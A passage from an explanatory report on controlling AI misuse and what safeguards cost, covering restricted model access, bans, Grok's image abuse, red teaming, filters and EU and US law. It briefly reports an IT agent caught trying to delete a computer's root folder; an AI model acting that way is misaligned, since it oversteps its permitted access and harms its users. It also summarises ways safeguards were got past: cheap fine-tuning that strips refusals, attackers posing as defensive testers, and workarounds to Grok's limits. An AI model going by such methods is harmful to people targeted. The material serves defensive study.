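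The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributes the breach to reliance on suppliers' systems instead of technical controls. The number of people with access adds to the problem. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026), citing Fortune, puts it at thousands across about 40 partner companies. If 3,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in over a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 95%. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". He also thought hostile governments almost certainly had access already, but the Discord case is not evidence of that.

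The group could use Mythos but did not obtain its weights, because Anthropic hosted the model. Anthropic could cancel the credentials and examine its own records, but Meta could do neither once LLaMA was on 4chan.

### Limits on fine-tuning, functions and volume

Fine-tuning gives customers some of the power that open weights would, so a provider may screen the training data, test the customised model or offer the service only to known customers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed the need for such controls in 2023, when they removed most of the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples and spending less than $0.20. Their experiment doesn't show how well later restrictions work. A provider can at least delete a customised model it finds dangerous.

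A provider can also limit what a customer's own clients may do. Anthropic accepts applications from security firms whose staff run Claude on a client's systems and hand over a finished report. The client never types a prompt or sees the model's raw output. Anthropic has not opened applications for products that clients operate themselves, even ones that offer only a fixed scan. This restriction limits how many people can direct the model, but leaves out clients who can't afford a specialist firm.

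Rate limits restrict how much one account can do in a given time. They slow attackers who need many attempts, but total use still grows with the number of accounts. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the social media platform X introduced image editing with the chatbot Grok as a free feature with daily limits. In early January 2026, Grok was posting nearly half a million images a day on X. If 100,000 people each made five images, they would reach that total without any account standing out.

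### Counting bans

Providers close accounts when they find misuse, and several publish threat reports. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude in a campaign to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November, it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets. The group had told Claude that it worked for a security company and was doing defensive tests. Identity checks are meant to verify claims like this. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

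OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Bengio and colleagues draw on security analyses like this one from companies to conclude that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real cyber operations. The reports are good evidence that such misuse happens and that providers catch some of it, but they can't show how much goes unnoticed.

The number of bans depends on how many people misuse a model and what share of them the provider catches. A thousand bans could mean the provider caught 80% of 1,250 offenders or 1% of 100,000. If the number doubles the next year, misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or the same people may have come back with new accounts.

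Deterrence is even harder to observe, because people who are deterred never open an account that could be banned. Some banned users will move to another provider or an open-weight model, and the number of bans doesn't show how many do this and how many give up. OpenAI expects the most advanced cyber capabilities to spread beyond a few American companies before long, which would make switching easier.

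Providers could learn more by measuring how long each offender was active before the ban, what help they had received by then and how many returned. They would have to compare records of banned users with each other to estimate how many moved elsewhere. Sharing those records would spread personal data, and a user banned by mistake at one company could end up banned everywhere.

### Grok before and after the January 2026 limits

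A sudden change to a deployed system can show more than a count of bans, because researchers can compare behaviour before and after it. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the edited pictures publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. It estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children and put the share at 65%.

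On 8 or 9 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's account on the platform to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that nobody could use the account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues report that the payment rule greatly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure for the period afterwards.

In *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, found that about half of the Grok images it sampled from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. If the total number of images had also halved, the number showing minimal clothing would have fallen by about 90%.

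Most of this drop came before the wider restriction, which *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) dates to 14 January. The payment rule may have caused the drop, but so may filters that X added without announcing them. Some users may also have lost interest or worried about the investigations that several governments had opened. The comparison shows that abuse on X's public feed became much less common within two weeks, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

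It also leaves out what people did on Grok's own app and website, where X's payment rule did not apply. *Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, found that the website required no login, payment or proof of age. AI Forensics found that the app and website could produce far more explicit pictures, including full nudity, than Grok did on X. Nobody outside the company could count the pictures people made there in private, so some of the abuse may have moved from X without outsiders seeing it.

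Later tests found gaps on both sides of this divide. Conger and colleagues write that after the wider restriction, Grok on X mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. TechSpot, citing The Verge, reports that people with free accounts could still make such edits through the apps and websites in Britain, where X said it blocked them to comply with the law. Malwarebytes (2026) describes a test by Reuters reporters after the new limits, in which Grok returned sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts.

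Reuters' 82% success rate is compatible with AI Forensics' figure of under 10% because they measure different things. Reuters chose prompts to test whether abuse was still possible. AI Forensics looked at images that users had requested, so its figure falls when people stop asking for abusive ones, even if the safeguard would have allowed them. A control can therefore greatly reduce casual abuse but do little against a determined person.

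Much of the abuse on X seems to have been casual. CIR collected about 1,600 requests from one hour on 7 January, and more than half used similar or repeated wording, though CIR's keyword search probably exaggerated the repetition. People who copy a prompt on impulse are the most likely to stop when they have to pay. Other users kept looking for ways around the limits. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two methods that users were exploiting to make child sexual abuse material.

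The company could settle more of this by releasing daily totals for X, the app and the website. Researchers could then see whether use of the app rose as images on X fell. They could also compare countries with and without legal blocks to help separate the effect of the blocks from declining interest everywhere.

### Fairness and privacy

Identity checks exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. An independent security tester can get Anthropic's Defense Access with a paid plan but can't apply for Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. Anthropic also considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic may therefore turn away a hospital's security team because of the government the hospital operates under.

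The companies also differ on whom they accept. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, while OpenAI includes defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. An applicant rejected by one provider may therefore be accepted by another, whether or not the rejection was justified.

OpenAI replies that clear criteria and automated checks are fairer than case-by-case decisions, and that no company should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves". Automation can reduce favouritism and waiting times, but it can also consistently reject people with unusual documents. Letting them appeal to a human reviewer would help. Anthropic points out that anyone can still use its general models to review code, find flaws in their own software and fix known ones. This limits what an excluded defender loses, although Anthropic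 admits that its public filters sometimes block harmless coding.

The privacy objection concerns both the identity check and the monitoring that follows. According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, Anthropic requires a government ID and a live selfie for certain features, which an outside company, Persona, verifies. Anthropic says it won't train models on the identity data, but that doesn't protect users if someone steals it, and the Mythos case shows that a supplier can be a weak point. A provider could reduce the risk by deleting the documents and keeping only the result of the check.

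Monitoring can expose even more, because security teams often work with confidential code and records of break-ins. Anthropic normally requires vetted users to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. It plans to let eligible companies store the data on cloud systems they control. Until then, it exempts some companies that already have an agreement that it will not keep their data. OpenAI may restrict its most permissive models for customers who want no data retention, because it would see little of what they were doing.

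CIR sees payment as a lighter form of identification. Billing details make users easier to trace and make it harder for them to return after a ban, though paying in cryptocurrency can weaken both effects. But X's payment rule drew criticism for turning abuse into something people could buy. CIR accepts payment as part of a solution only if the company also blocks abusive requests and punishes offenders.

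### Faults in the control and in the organisation

Some access controls can fail even when the company and its suppliers carry them out exactly as designed. Meta could have checked every LLaMA applicant perfectly and still had no way to stop an approved person from copying the weights. Qi and colleagues' experiment also exposed a flaw in the design of OpenAI's control, because they used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI offered to customers.

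The Mythos case was mainly a failure of the organisations around the control. Anthropic had restricted the model to approved users, but outsiders got in through a contractor's credentials. With Grok, xAI made a management decision to apply the restriction first on X, which left the same abuse possible on its own app and website. The control itself was also faulty on X, where swimsuits still got through because the rule covered too narrow a range of clothing.

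A ban can only follow misuse that somebody has detected, so some delay is unavoidable, but staffing and monitoring determine whether it lasts an hour or a month. Access controls also depend on the sales channel. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, does not yet let people review automated safety warnings, so Anthropic offers its vetted programme there only to customers with a data retention exemption.

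Developers can often fix organisational faults without changing the model. Anthropic gave Defense Access users until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys, which work for anyone who has them, and to adopt a login method that resists phishing. These rules make stolen credentials less useful, but they can't stop an approved user from logging in and letting someone else use the model.

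## What each measure costs the developer

Developers publish much less about what their safety work costs than about how well it performs. No firm disclosed the full cost of a red-teaming exercise, according to *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator.

Each available price covers only part of the total cost. Ofcom collected pay rates for testers and estimated the staff time for a hypothetical exercise. Prices for hired teams come from companies promoting their own services. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* promotes the consultancy's advice, and Toloka's *We red-teamed an AI agent in 4 hours* promotes the company's tests. Benchmark researchers report computing costs in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) and *EarlyEval*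 (2026). The head of a testing company gives a price for the material for a hard cybersecurity test in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Estimates of legal costs mostly concern the EU's AI Act, which puts its heaviest product rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from the think tank CEPS, explains figures from a study that CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission. The Future Society, which published *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats the official estimate from 2021 and adds a survey of companies.

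| Measure | Published figure | Source | What it covers | Rises with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testers for GPT-4 | About $100 an hour | Ofcom, 2024 | Pay for 50 people, 10 to 40 hours each | Hours |
| Crowdworkers at Anthropic | $15–20 an hour | Ofcom, 2024 | Pay for 324 people over eight months | Hours |
| First in-house red team | 143 staff days | Ofcom, 2024 | One kind of harm, without computing or repairs | Kinds of harm |
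| Hired red team | $25,000–200,000 | Forrester, undated, consultancy figure | Basic automated tests up to the whole system | Scope |
| Hired human testers for an agent | About $180–720 | Toloka, undated, vendor price | Two to eight kinds of risk | Kinds of risk |
| Unpublished software flaw for a cyber test | $50,000–100,000 | Axios, July 2026 | One flaw | Test tasks |
| One benchmark, one model | $0.57–1,265 | *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, April 2025 prices | Three benchmarks on three models | Versions tested |
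| Eight benchmarks, one agent | About $800 | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, March 2026 | Median API fees | Versions tested |
| One coding benchmark, one agent | Several hundred to over $2,200 | *EarlyEval*, September 2026 | One pass with a leading model | Versions tested |
| Input and output filters | 23.7% more computing, later about 1% | Anthropic, 2025 and 2026, developer's figures | Anthropic's filters on its own models | Use |
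| Quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | CEPS, 2021 | A firm with a high-risk product and no such system | Mostly fixed |
| Other AI Act duties | Up to about €10,000, in some cases plus €3,000–7,500 for verification | European Commission, 2021 estimate | One high-risk product | Products |
| Evaluations and paperwork for a general-purpose model | About €0.8–1.4 million | The Future Society, 2023 | A draft of the AI Act | Model size, slowly |

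Of the costs in this table, only the cost of filtering rises directly with the number of customers. A firm with a hundred customers could pay as much for a red team or a benchmark as a firm with a million, so these costs burden small firms most.

### Testers' time

The 50 outside experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI worked between 500 and 2,000 hours in total. At $100 an hour, their pay came to between $50,000 and $200,000. That excludes the cost of the staff who recruited them, sorted their findings and fixed the faults.

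Ofcom's hypothetical exercise better illustrates the surrounding work. A social media service used mainly by children wants to add a chatbot that produces text and pictures, and tests whether the chatbot will generate content that encourages eating disorders. The team has an AI specialist, an eating disorder specialist and ten technologists. They write prompts by hand, use a language model to expand them to 10,000, and use classifiers to judge the answers.

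Running the attacks takes 55 of the 143 staff days. The rest go to planning, analysis and writing the report, so even complete automation of the attacks would save at most 38% of the time. If a firm with three employees did all the work itself, each would spend nearly ten weeks on it. Ofcom expects repeat exercises to cost less and points out that a firm can start much smaller, with one person checking a few kinds of harm.

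Ofcom left out computing costs because it thought most services could use equipment they already had. The exercise would need at least four A100s, which are high-end AI chips, and Ofcom accepts that small companies without them may pay more. Audio and video also raise the cost, because people take longer to review them than text.

Hiring outsiders replaces staff time with a fee. At the top of Forrester's range, the fee covers an assessment of the whole system, including the servers and connections around the model. Forrester doesn't explain how it arrived at the range. Toloka's much lower price works out to $90 for each kind of risk, and its testers try each one at least three times through the product's normal interface. If an attack fails three times, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, so a test this small can expose an obvious fault but provides almost no evidence that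 a product is safe.

Some security companies publish how long their reviews take. Trail of Bits lists two weeks for a 2023 review of SafeTensors, a file format for model weights, and four weeks for YOLOv7, an image-recognition model. Both were security reviews of AI software, so they are a poor guide to the time needed to test a chatbot's answers.

Snap, which runs Snapchat, tested its AI features with a bug bounty run through the security company HackerOne. It gave the hackers about a hundred descriptions of forbidden images and paid for each vulnerability they found. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's safety team as saying that many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. A small firm could do the same without hiring AI specialists, but it would need to cap total payments because a badly protected product could lead to a large bill.

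### Computing bills

The cost of running a benchmark depends heavily on the model. In April 2025, running the hardest part of GAIA, a test of AI assistants, cost an estimated $1,265 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9.37 with the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, cost $197 with GPT-4.5 and $1.57 with DeepSeek-R1. These prices are now outdated, but the gap between them is a good reason for a developer to check what a model costs to run before choosing tests for it.

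Agents cost more to test than chatbots because they take many steps on each task, reading files, running programs and retrying after failures. The 242 agent runs in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cost about $46,000, or $190 each on average. These benchmarks mostly measure ability, but a safety test with equally long runs would use about as much computing power.

One pass is rarely enough, since every change to the agent can introduce a new fault. At $500 a pass, testing 30 versions costs $15,000. *EarlyEval* proposes to save money by predicting an agent's result before it finishes the task. This may work better for estimating an overall score than for finding a rare dangerous action, which could come near the end of a run.

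The hardest tests can also require expensive material. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cyber benchmark in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. His company would have to buy those flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At the prices he gave, ten would cost between $500,000 and $1 million. One AI company suggested that its model could look for flaws on the open internet instead, which would save money but expose other people's systems to the test.

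Outside testers told Axios that some developers now give them days instead of weeks to test before a release. They often share a single connection with a limit on requests, so they cannot run large tests in the time available. Shorter testing gets the developer's product to market sooner but makes the test results weaker evidence.

### Free tools, benchmarks and filters

Inspect, a free testing framework from AISI, includes prompt collections and ready-made code for running benchmarks. It also records model usage for each test. *AstaBench* (2025) describes a toolkit that converts this usage to dollars at fixed prices, so that later price changes don't distort comparisons. A small firm can run a few tasks to estimate the full cost before committing to it.

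PyRIT, Microsoft's attack tool, and garak, Nvidia's scanner for weaknesses in language models, are also free. The developer still pays for the model's answers and for someone to set up the tool and read the results.

Shared benchmarks save a developer the work of writing prompts. MLCommons, an industry and research group, released a trial version of one in April 2024 with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. The benchmark used Llama Guard, an open filter model from Meta, to judge the answers. The Allen Institute for AI has published 100,000 prompts for testing whether a model produces toxic text, and Singapore's government offers a catalogue of tests through its AI Verify programme.

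Developers can train on public prompts, a weakness that a custom red team avoids. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. The MLCommons trial covered only text, so it would have missed harmful pictures from a chatbot like the one in Ofcom's example.

Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, another open filter model, are free to download, but they need hardware to run on and staff to maintain them. The lack of common standards for safety tools, which François and colleagues criticise, adds to development time and therefore cost.

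Independent tests of older filters show why a firm should check a filter's accuracy before relying on it. In an Ofcom study of hate speech detectors, one popular tool misidentified 87% of the real hate speech in the test set. That result is not direct evidence about Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, but it shows that a popular tool can be inaccurate. The check can be cheap because a small sample would expose such a high error rate. Given 50 labelled examples of hate speech, a firm would expect such a tool to catch only six or seven.

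Filters also flag harmless material. One model developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had flagged belly buttons as sexual content, and had flagged adults holding alcoholic drinks when they should have flagged only children. OpenAI found that automated classifiers labelled content about as well as lightly trained human moderators, but worse than experienced ones. A firm that replaces expert reviewers with a free filter may therefore save on wages but miss more harmful content.

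### Costs that grow with use

A firm that spends $10,000 a month on computing would pay another $2,370 for a filter that adds 23.7%, and $100 for one that adds 1%. Anthropic reached the 1% figure by designing a system around its own large models. A firm that runs a freely available filter beside a small model might pay proportionally more, because the filter could be nearly as large as the model it protects.

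Reviewing flagged requests also takes more work as traffic grows. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would wrongly block about 500. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 42 hours of work a day. A service with 10,000 requests a day would wrongly block about five, which would take 25 minutes to review. Small firms have an advantage here, but they still need someone available at night if an alert could mean serious harm.

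The total cost of identity checks rises with each applicant, including those the provider rejects. The checks also require fixed work, such as writing the criteria, securing the documents and handling appeals. By contrast, a trial that measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task costs the same however many customers the product has. It needs participants, a comparison group without the model and specialists to judge the results.

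The cost of a delayed launch is harder to calculate. Claude Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June 2026, but multiplying its daily sales by 19 wouldn't give Anthropic's loss, because some customers could switch to an older Claude model and keep paying, while others might leave for good. For a start-up, the more pressing cost may be wages. A start-up that spends €30,000 a month and has €180,000 in the bank would use a third of its money during a two-month delay without income.

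Planning ahead can shorten delays. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that measures differ greatly in the time and resources they need, and that some organisations forecast risks so they can start work early. A firm that designs a filter only after a test fails loses time and still has to pay for the filter.

### The dispute over the AI Act's costs

The study that CEPS helped write estimated that the AI Act's requirements would add as much as 17% to investment in a high-risk system for a firm that did none of the required work already. The Commission's lower estimate, a maximum of about €10,000 per product, was for a firm that followed standard business procedures. It excluded the cost of setting up a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*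 (2021), Commission staff thought including this cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such a system.

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the same study to reach much higher totals in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He also put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS replied that he had apparently applied the 17% to all investment in AI, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. It also objected that many firms already did some of the required work.

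CEPS was right that this greatly exaggerated the cost to the economy. But Mueller's figure for a single firm is close to CEPS's upper estimate of €330,000 to set up a quality system plus €71,400 to maintain it for a year. CEPS stressed that only firms without such a system would pay the full amount. Mueller told Tech Monitor that this supported his point, because established companies would avoid a cost that new ones had to pay. For a start-up entering a high-risk market, that argument is stronger than his €31 billion total.

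The share of systems that count as high-risk was also in dispute. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, asked it for a new assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, partly because he thought the definition covered more than 10% of systems. A larger share would raise the cost to the economy, but not the cost to a firm already in the high-risk category.

Industry groups have since published high estimates too. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which puts annual costs at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification. The association represents companies that would have to pay. Its *Stellungnahme KIBV Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) quotes a mid-sized company that had spent heavily on staff and consultants "without any of this generating real value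 for the product". That is evidence of a real burden, but a safety rule can protect other people even if it adds nothing to the company's product.

In November 2025 the Commission wrote that there were still no reliable calculations of actual compliance costs, because most of the Act did not yet apply. Its survey of companies that had volunteered to comply early received 44 responses. A fifth of those who answered the relevant question expected their costs to be at least 80% higher if official technical standards were not available. About 17% estimated that the duty to train staff in AI cost them up to €50,000 a year, but respondents could skip sections, so this was at most seven companies.

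The Commission has proposed simpler duties for smaller companies, including shorter technical documentation. Eunews (2025) reports that this is expected to save at least €225 million a year. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the wider package simplistic and one-sided, and warns that some changes could add legal uncertainty, which would cost firms money.

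The Future Society estimated compliance costs for companies that train large general-purpose models. For the smallest model covered, it puts internal evaluations at €362,500, assuming five extra staff work on them for three months at San Francisco salaries. Outside evaluation adds about €101,000, and documentation and a quality system add €360,000. The total is 1.34% of the €61 million it would take to build the model. For a model costing €2 billion, the share falls to 0.07%, because the model costs 33 times as much to build but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much.

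Some of The Future Society's assumptions raise its cost estimate, such as the salaries and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. But it also counts the purchase of chips as part of the investment, which makes the percentages smaller than they would be for a developer that rents computing power. The price of outside evaluation is a projection for a mature market, since non-profits and universities did most of this work at the time. If a developer with a budget of €5 million had to pay the same €824,000, it would spend about 16% of its budget on compliance.

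## Which measures suit which organisations, and how a small developer can choose

A small developer can use only the measures that its control over the model and the surrounding service allows, and its budget limits how much safety work it can do.

### Four positions

A frontier developer that hosts its own model, such as Anthropic, controls the training, the servers and the customer accounts, so it can use almost every measure. A publisher of open weights has the same control only until it releases them.

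A firm that fine-tunes another company's model chooses what data to add and how people access the fine-tuned model. If it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it can filter requests and close accounts, but it loses that control if it publishes the altered weights, as the original publisher did.

A firm that builds an application on an API chooses the instructions, the connected tools and the customers, but it can't change the model's weights. Some APIs also withhold the model's probability scores. François and colleagues note that a developer can't calculate some standard measures of accuracy without these scores.

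A company that hosts some models and publishes the weights of others has to choose measures separately for each. OpenAI, for example, hosts GPT-6 Astra but has published the weights of gpt-oss.

The four positions in the table are hosts, publishers, fine-tuners and application builders. The costs are rough estimates for a small product. Low means up to about $1,000 and a few days of staff time, medium means up to about $25,000, and high means more.

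| Measure | Who can use it | Cost | Evidence | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing what the product does | All, most easily application builders | Low | Developers' accounts, no trials | Reduce harm from the functions that remain |
| Complaint button and incident log | All, though publishers hear little about copies | Low | Expert opinion | Reveal harm that users don't notice |
| Red teaming by staff | All | Low to medium | Case histories, no controlled trials | Prove that a product is safe |
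| Red teaming by outsiders | All | Medium to high | Case histories, no controlled trials | Repair what it finds |
| Input and output filters | Hosts, application builders, fine-tuners that host | Low to medium | Strongest: attacks with and without the filter | Protect downloaded weights |
| Refusal training | Hosts, publishers, fine-tuners | Low to medium | Many attack tests, which also show how it fails | Withstand determined fine-tuning |
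| Filtering the original training data | Hosts and publishers that train from scratch | Medium | Experiments on small models | Keep out facts that a user supplies |
| Staged release | All, but publishers only before publication | Low, plus delayed income | Case histories | Reveal very rare faults |
| Identity checks | Hosts, application builders, fine-tuners that host | Medium | Little on whether they reduce misuse | Stop an approved user from lending out an account |
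| Monitoring and bans | Hosts, application builders, fine-tuners that host | Low while traffic is small | Proof that providers catch some misuse, but no reliable share | Take back an answer |
| Tampering test | Publishers, fine-tuners that publish | Medium to high | One detailed case, gpt-oss | Anticipate later attack methods |
| Independent audit | All, but mainly worthwhile for frontier developers | High | Expert opinion | Reduce harm unless managers act on it |

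The evidence is strongest for filters, but most of it comes from large developers' tests of their own systems and may not apply to a free filter.

There is less evidence for some of the cheapest measures, but a firm can still try them because it can remove a badly chosen restriction within hours. Publishing a model's weights requires much better evidence because the firm can't undo it.

### Legal duties by size

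The EU's AI Act bases duties mainly on what a firm makes. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents, even if they are small companies.

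Few small developers come near that level. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if it uses more than about a third of the original's training compute, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, including possible exemptions from some reporting commitments. The Act also caps most fines for these companies at a fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is lower, while the cap for larger companies is whichever is higher.

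Application builders and fine-tuners have duties for the product they sell. They have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If the product is high-risk, it will also have to meet the stricter product rules once these apply.

Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful models. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

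| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Has trained no model with more than 10^26 calculations | None under these three laws |
| Has trained such a model, annual revenue up to $500 million | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Has trained such a model, annual revenue above $500 million | All of these, plus publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments and, in Illinois, get a yearly independent audit |

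California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties do not apply until 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* also lists a $100 million computing-cost test and a 100-victim threshold for New York, but the amended text contains neither.

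Before the governor signed the Illinois bill, the law firm Akerman estimated that it would reach perhaps a dozen companies, and wrote that start-ups and firms using other companies' models were exempt. The claim about start-ups is slightly too broad, because a start-up that used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model would have the duties in the middle row. In New York and Illinois, though, the fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

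All three laws count the computing power used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training, so a small amount of fine-tuning could push a model over the threshold. But the California and New York laws apply only to a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so on a plain reading they do not cover a firm that slightly alters someone else's very large model. An earlier version of the Illinois bill is less explicit about this, so a firm working with a model of that size should ask a lawyer.

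Even above the thresholds, the laws cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. A chatbot that gives one patient the wrong dose falls under other laws, such as those on consumer protection, product liability, privacy and medical devices, many of which apply to firms of any size.

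Federal law could change developers' duties more than those of application builders. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that by late November no federal statute had overridden state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would keep state rules for firms that deploy AI. One of its sponsors wants to keep stricter state laws as well.

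Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argues that differing state rules burden small businesses most. His argument is weak for the three frontier laws, because their shared thresholds exclude nearly all small firms. It is stronger for online safety rules, his main example, where one law may require a service to verify users' ages while another restricts the data it can keep to do so.

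### What an application builder inherits

An application builder benefits from the model's refusal training, the provider's account monitoring and any fixes the provider makes on its servers. It often gets filters too, and some providers rewrite risky prompts, according to François and colleagues. FAR.AI's tests found that these protections differ widely between providers, so choosing a provider carefully may be the cheapest protection.

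The protections a small developer inherits from its model provider deal mainly with harms that concern every customer, such as weapons instructions. The provider doesn't know what a correct answer looks like in a particular pharmacy or school. François and colleagues give the example of speech-to-text tools that doctors use to transcribe consultations. Researchers found that these tools had inserted racial remarks, violent language and imaginary treatments into patients' records. The doctors weren't misusing the tools, and a filter for weapons instructions would not catch an imaginary treatment. The developer has to test for such errors in its own setting.

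It also has to restrict what the model can reach. A developer interviewed by Lee and colleagues described an IT agent that security staff caught trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer.

What users type normally goes to the provider, so the builder needs to check how long the provider keeps it. The PAPILLON tool uses an open model on the builder's machine to write requests that leave out private details. A provider's update can also change how an application behaves when the builder's code has not changed, so the builder can keep a set of test conversations and rerun them after each update.

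A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model and hosts it inherits only the safeguards trained into the weights, and its fine-tuning may weaken those. It has to add its own filters, monitoring and account controls. Mistral, a French AI company, sells a hosted filter that works with open models, but using it would mean sending users' messages to another company.

### Choosing in five steps

1. List the harms the product could add. A cheap way to do this is to draw the diagram of causes, consequences and controls that Lee and colleagues used in their interviews. A serious harm with no controls marked needs attention first.
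2. Rule out measures that the firm's position makes impossible. This stops it from paying for, say, an account-monitoring system for a model that people will run at home.
3. Do first what is cheap and reversible, such as removing a risky function, installing a free filter or limiting the number of users.
4. Buy outside testing only for harms that the staff can't judge. Programmers can see that a chatbot has revealed a password, but they may not recognise a dangerous drug combination.
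5. Write down, before testing, what result would delay the launch and who can order the delay. Lee and colleagues found that developers hesitated over fixes that conflicted with their schedules, so a limit chosen after the results are in may suit the schedule better than the users.

One developer in those interviews set a minimum score of 80% for an IT agent, because below that the agent was "actively harming your system". The right minimum depends on the harm an error could cause. For example, a health chatbot that recognised 80% of emergencies would miss one in five.

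### A 12-person firm with $50,000

Suppose a firm with 12 employees wants to fine-tune an open-weight model to answer adults' health questions in English and Spanish. It will host the model first and publish the weights six months later. It has $50,000 for outside spending, and wages are paid separately. Everything about this firm is assumed, including its prices, traffic, limits and test results.

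| Purpose | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| First test by clinicians, 80 hours at $150 | $12,000 |
| Second test after repairs, 40 hours | $6,000 |
| Legal advice on medical devices and health data | $6,000 |
| Computing for the filter, tests and logs | $4,000 |
| Clinicians' test of the bare weights, 40 hours | $6,000 |
| Comparison with the original model after removing refusals | $8,000 |
| Reserve for repairs and one more test | $8,000 |

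The three state laws don't apply, because the firm's training takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 calculations. The legal advice is still worth buying early, because whether the product counts as a medical device depends largely on what the firm says it is for. A chatbot marketed as diagnosing illness faces much stricter rules than one marketed as explaining a leaflet.

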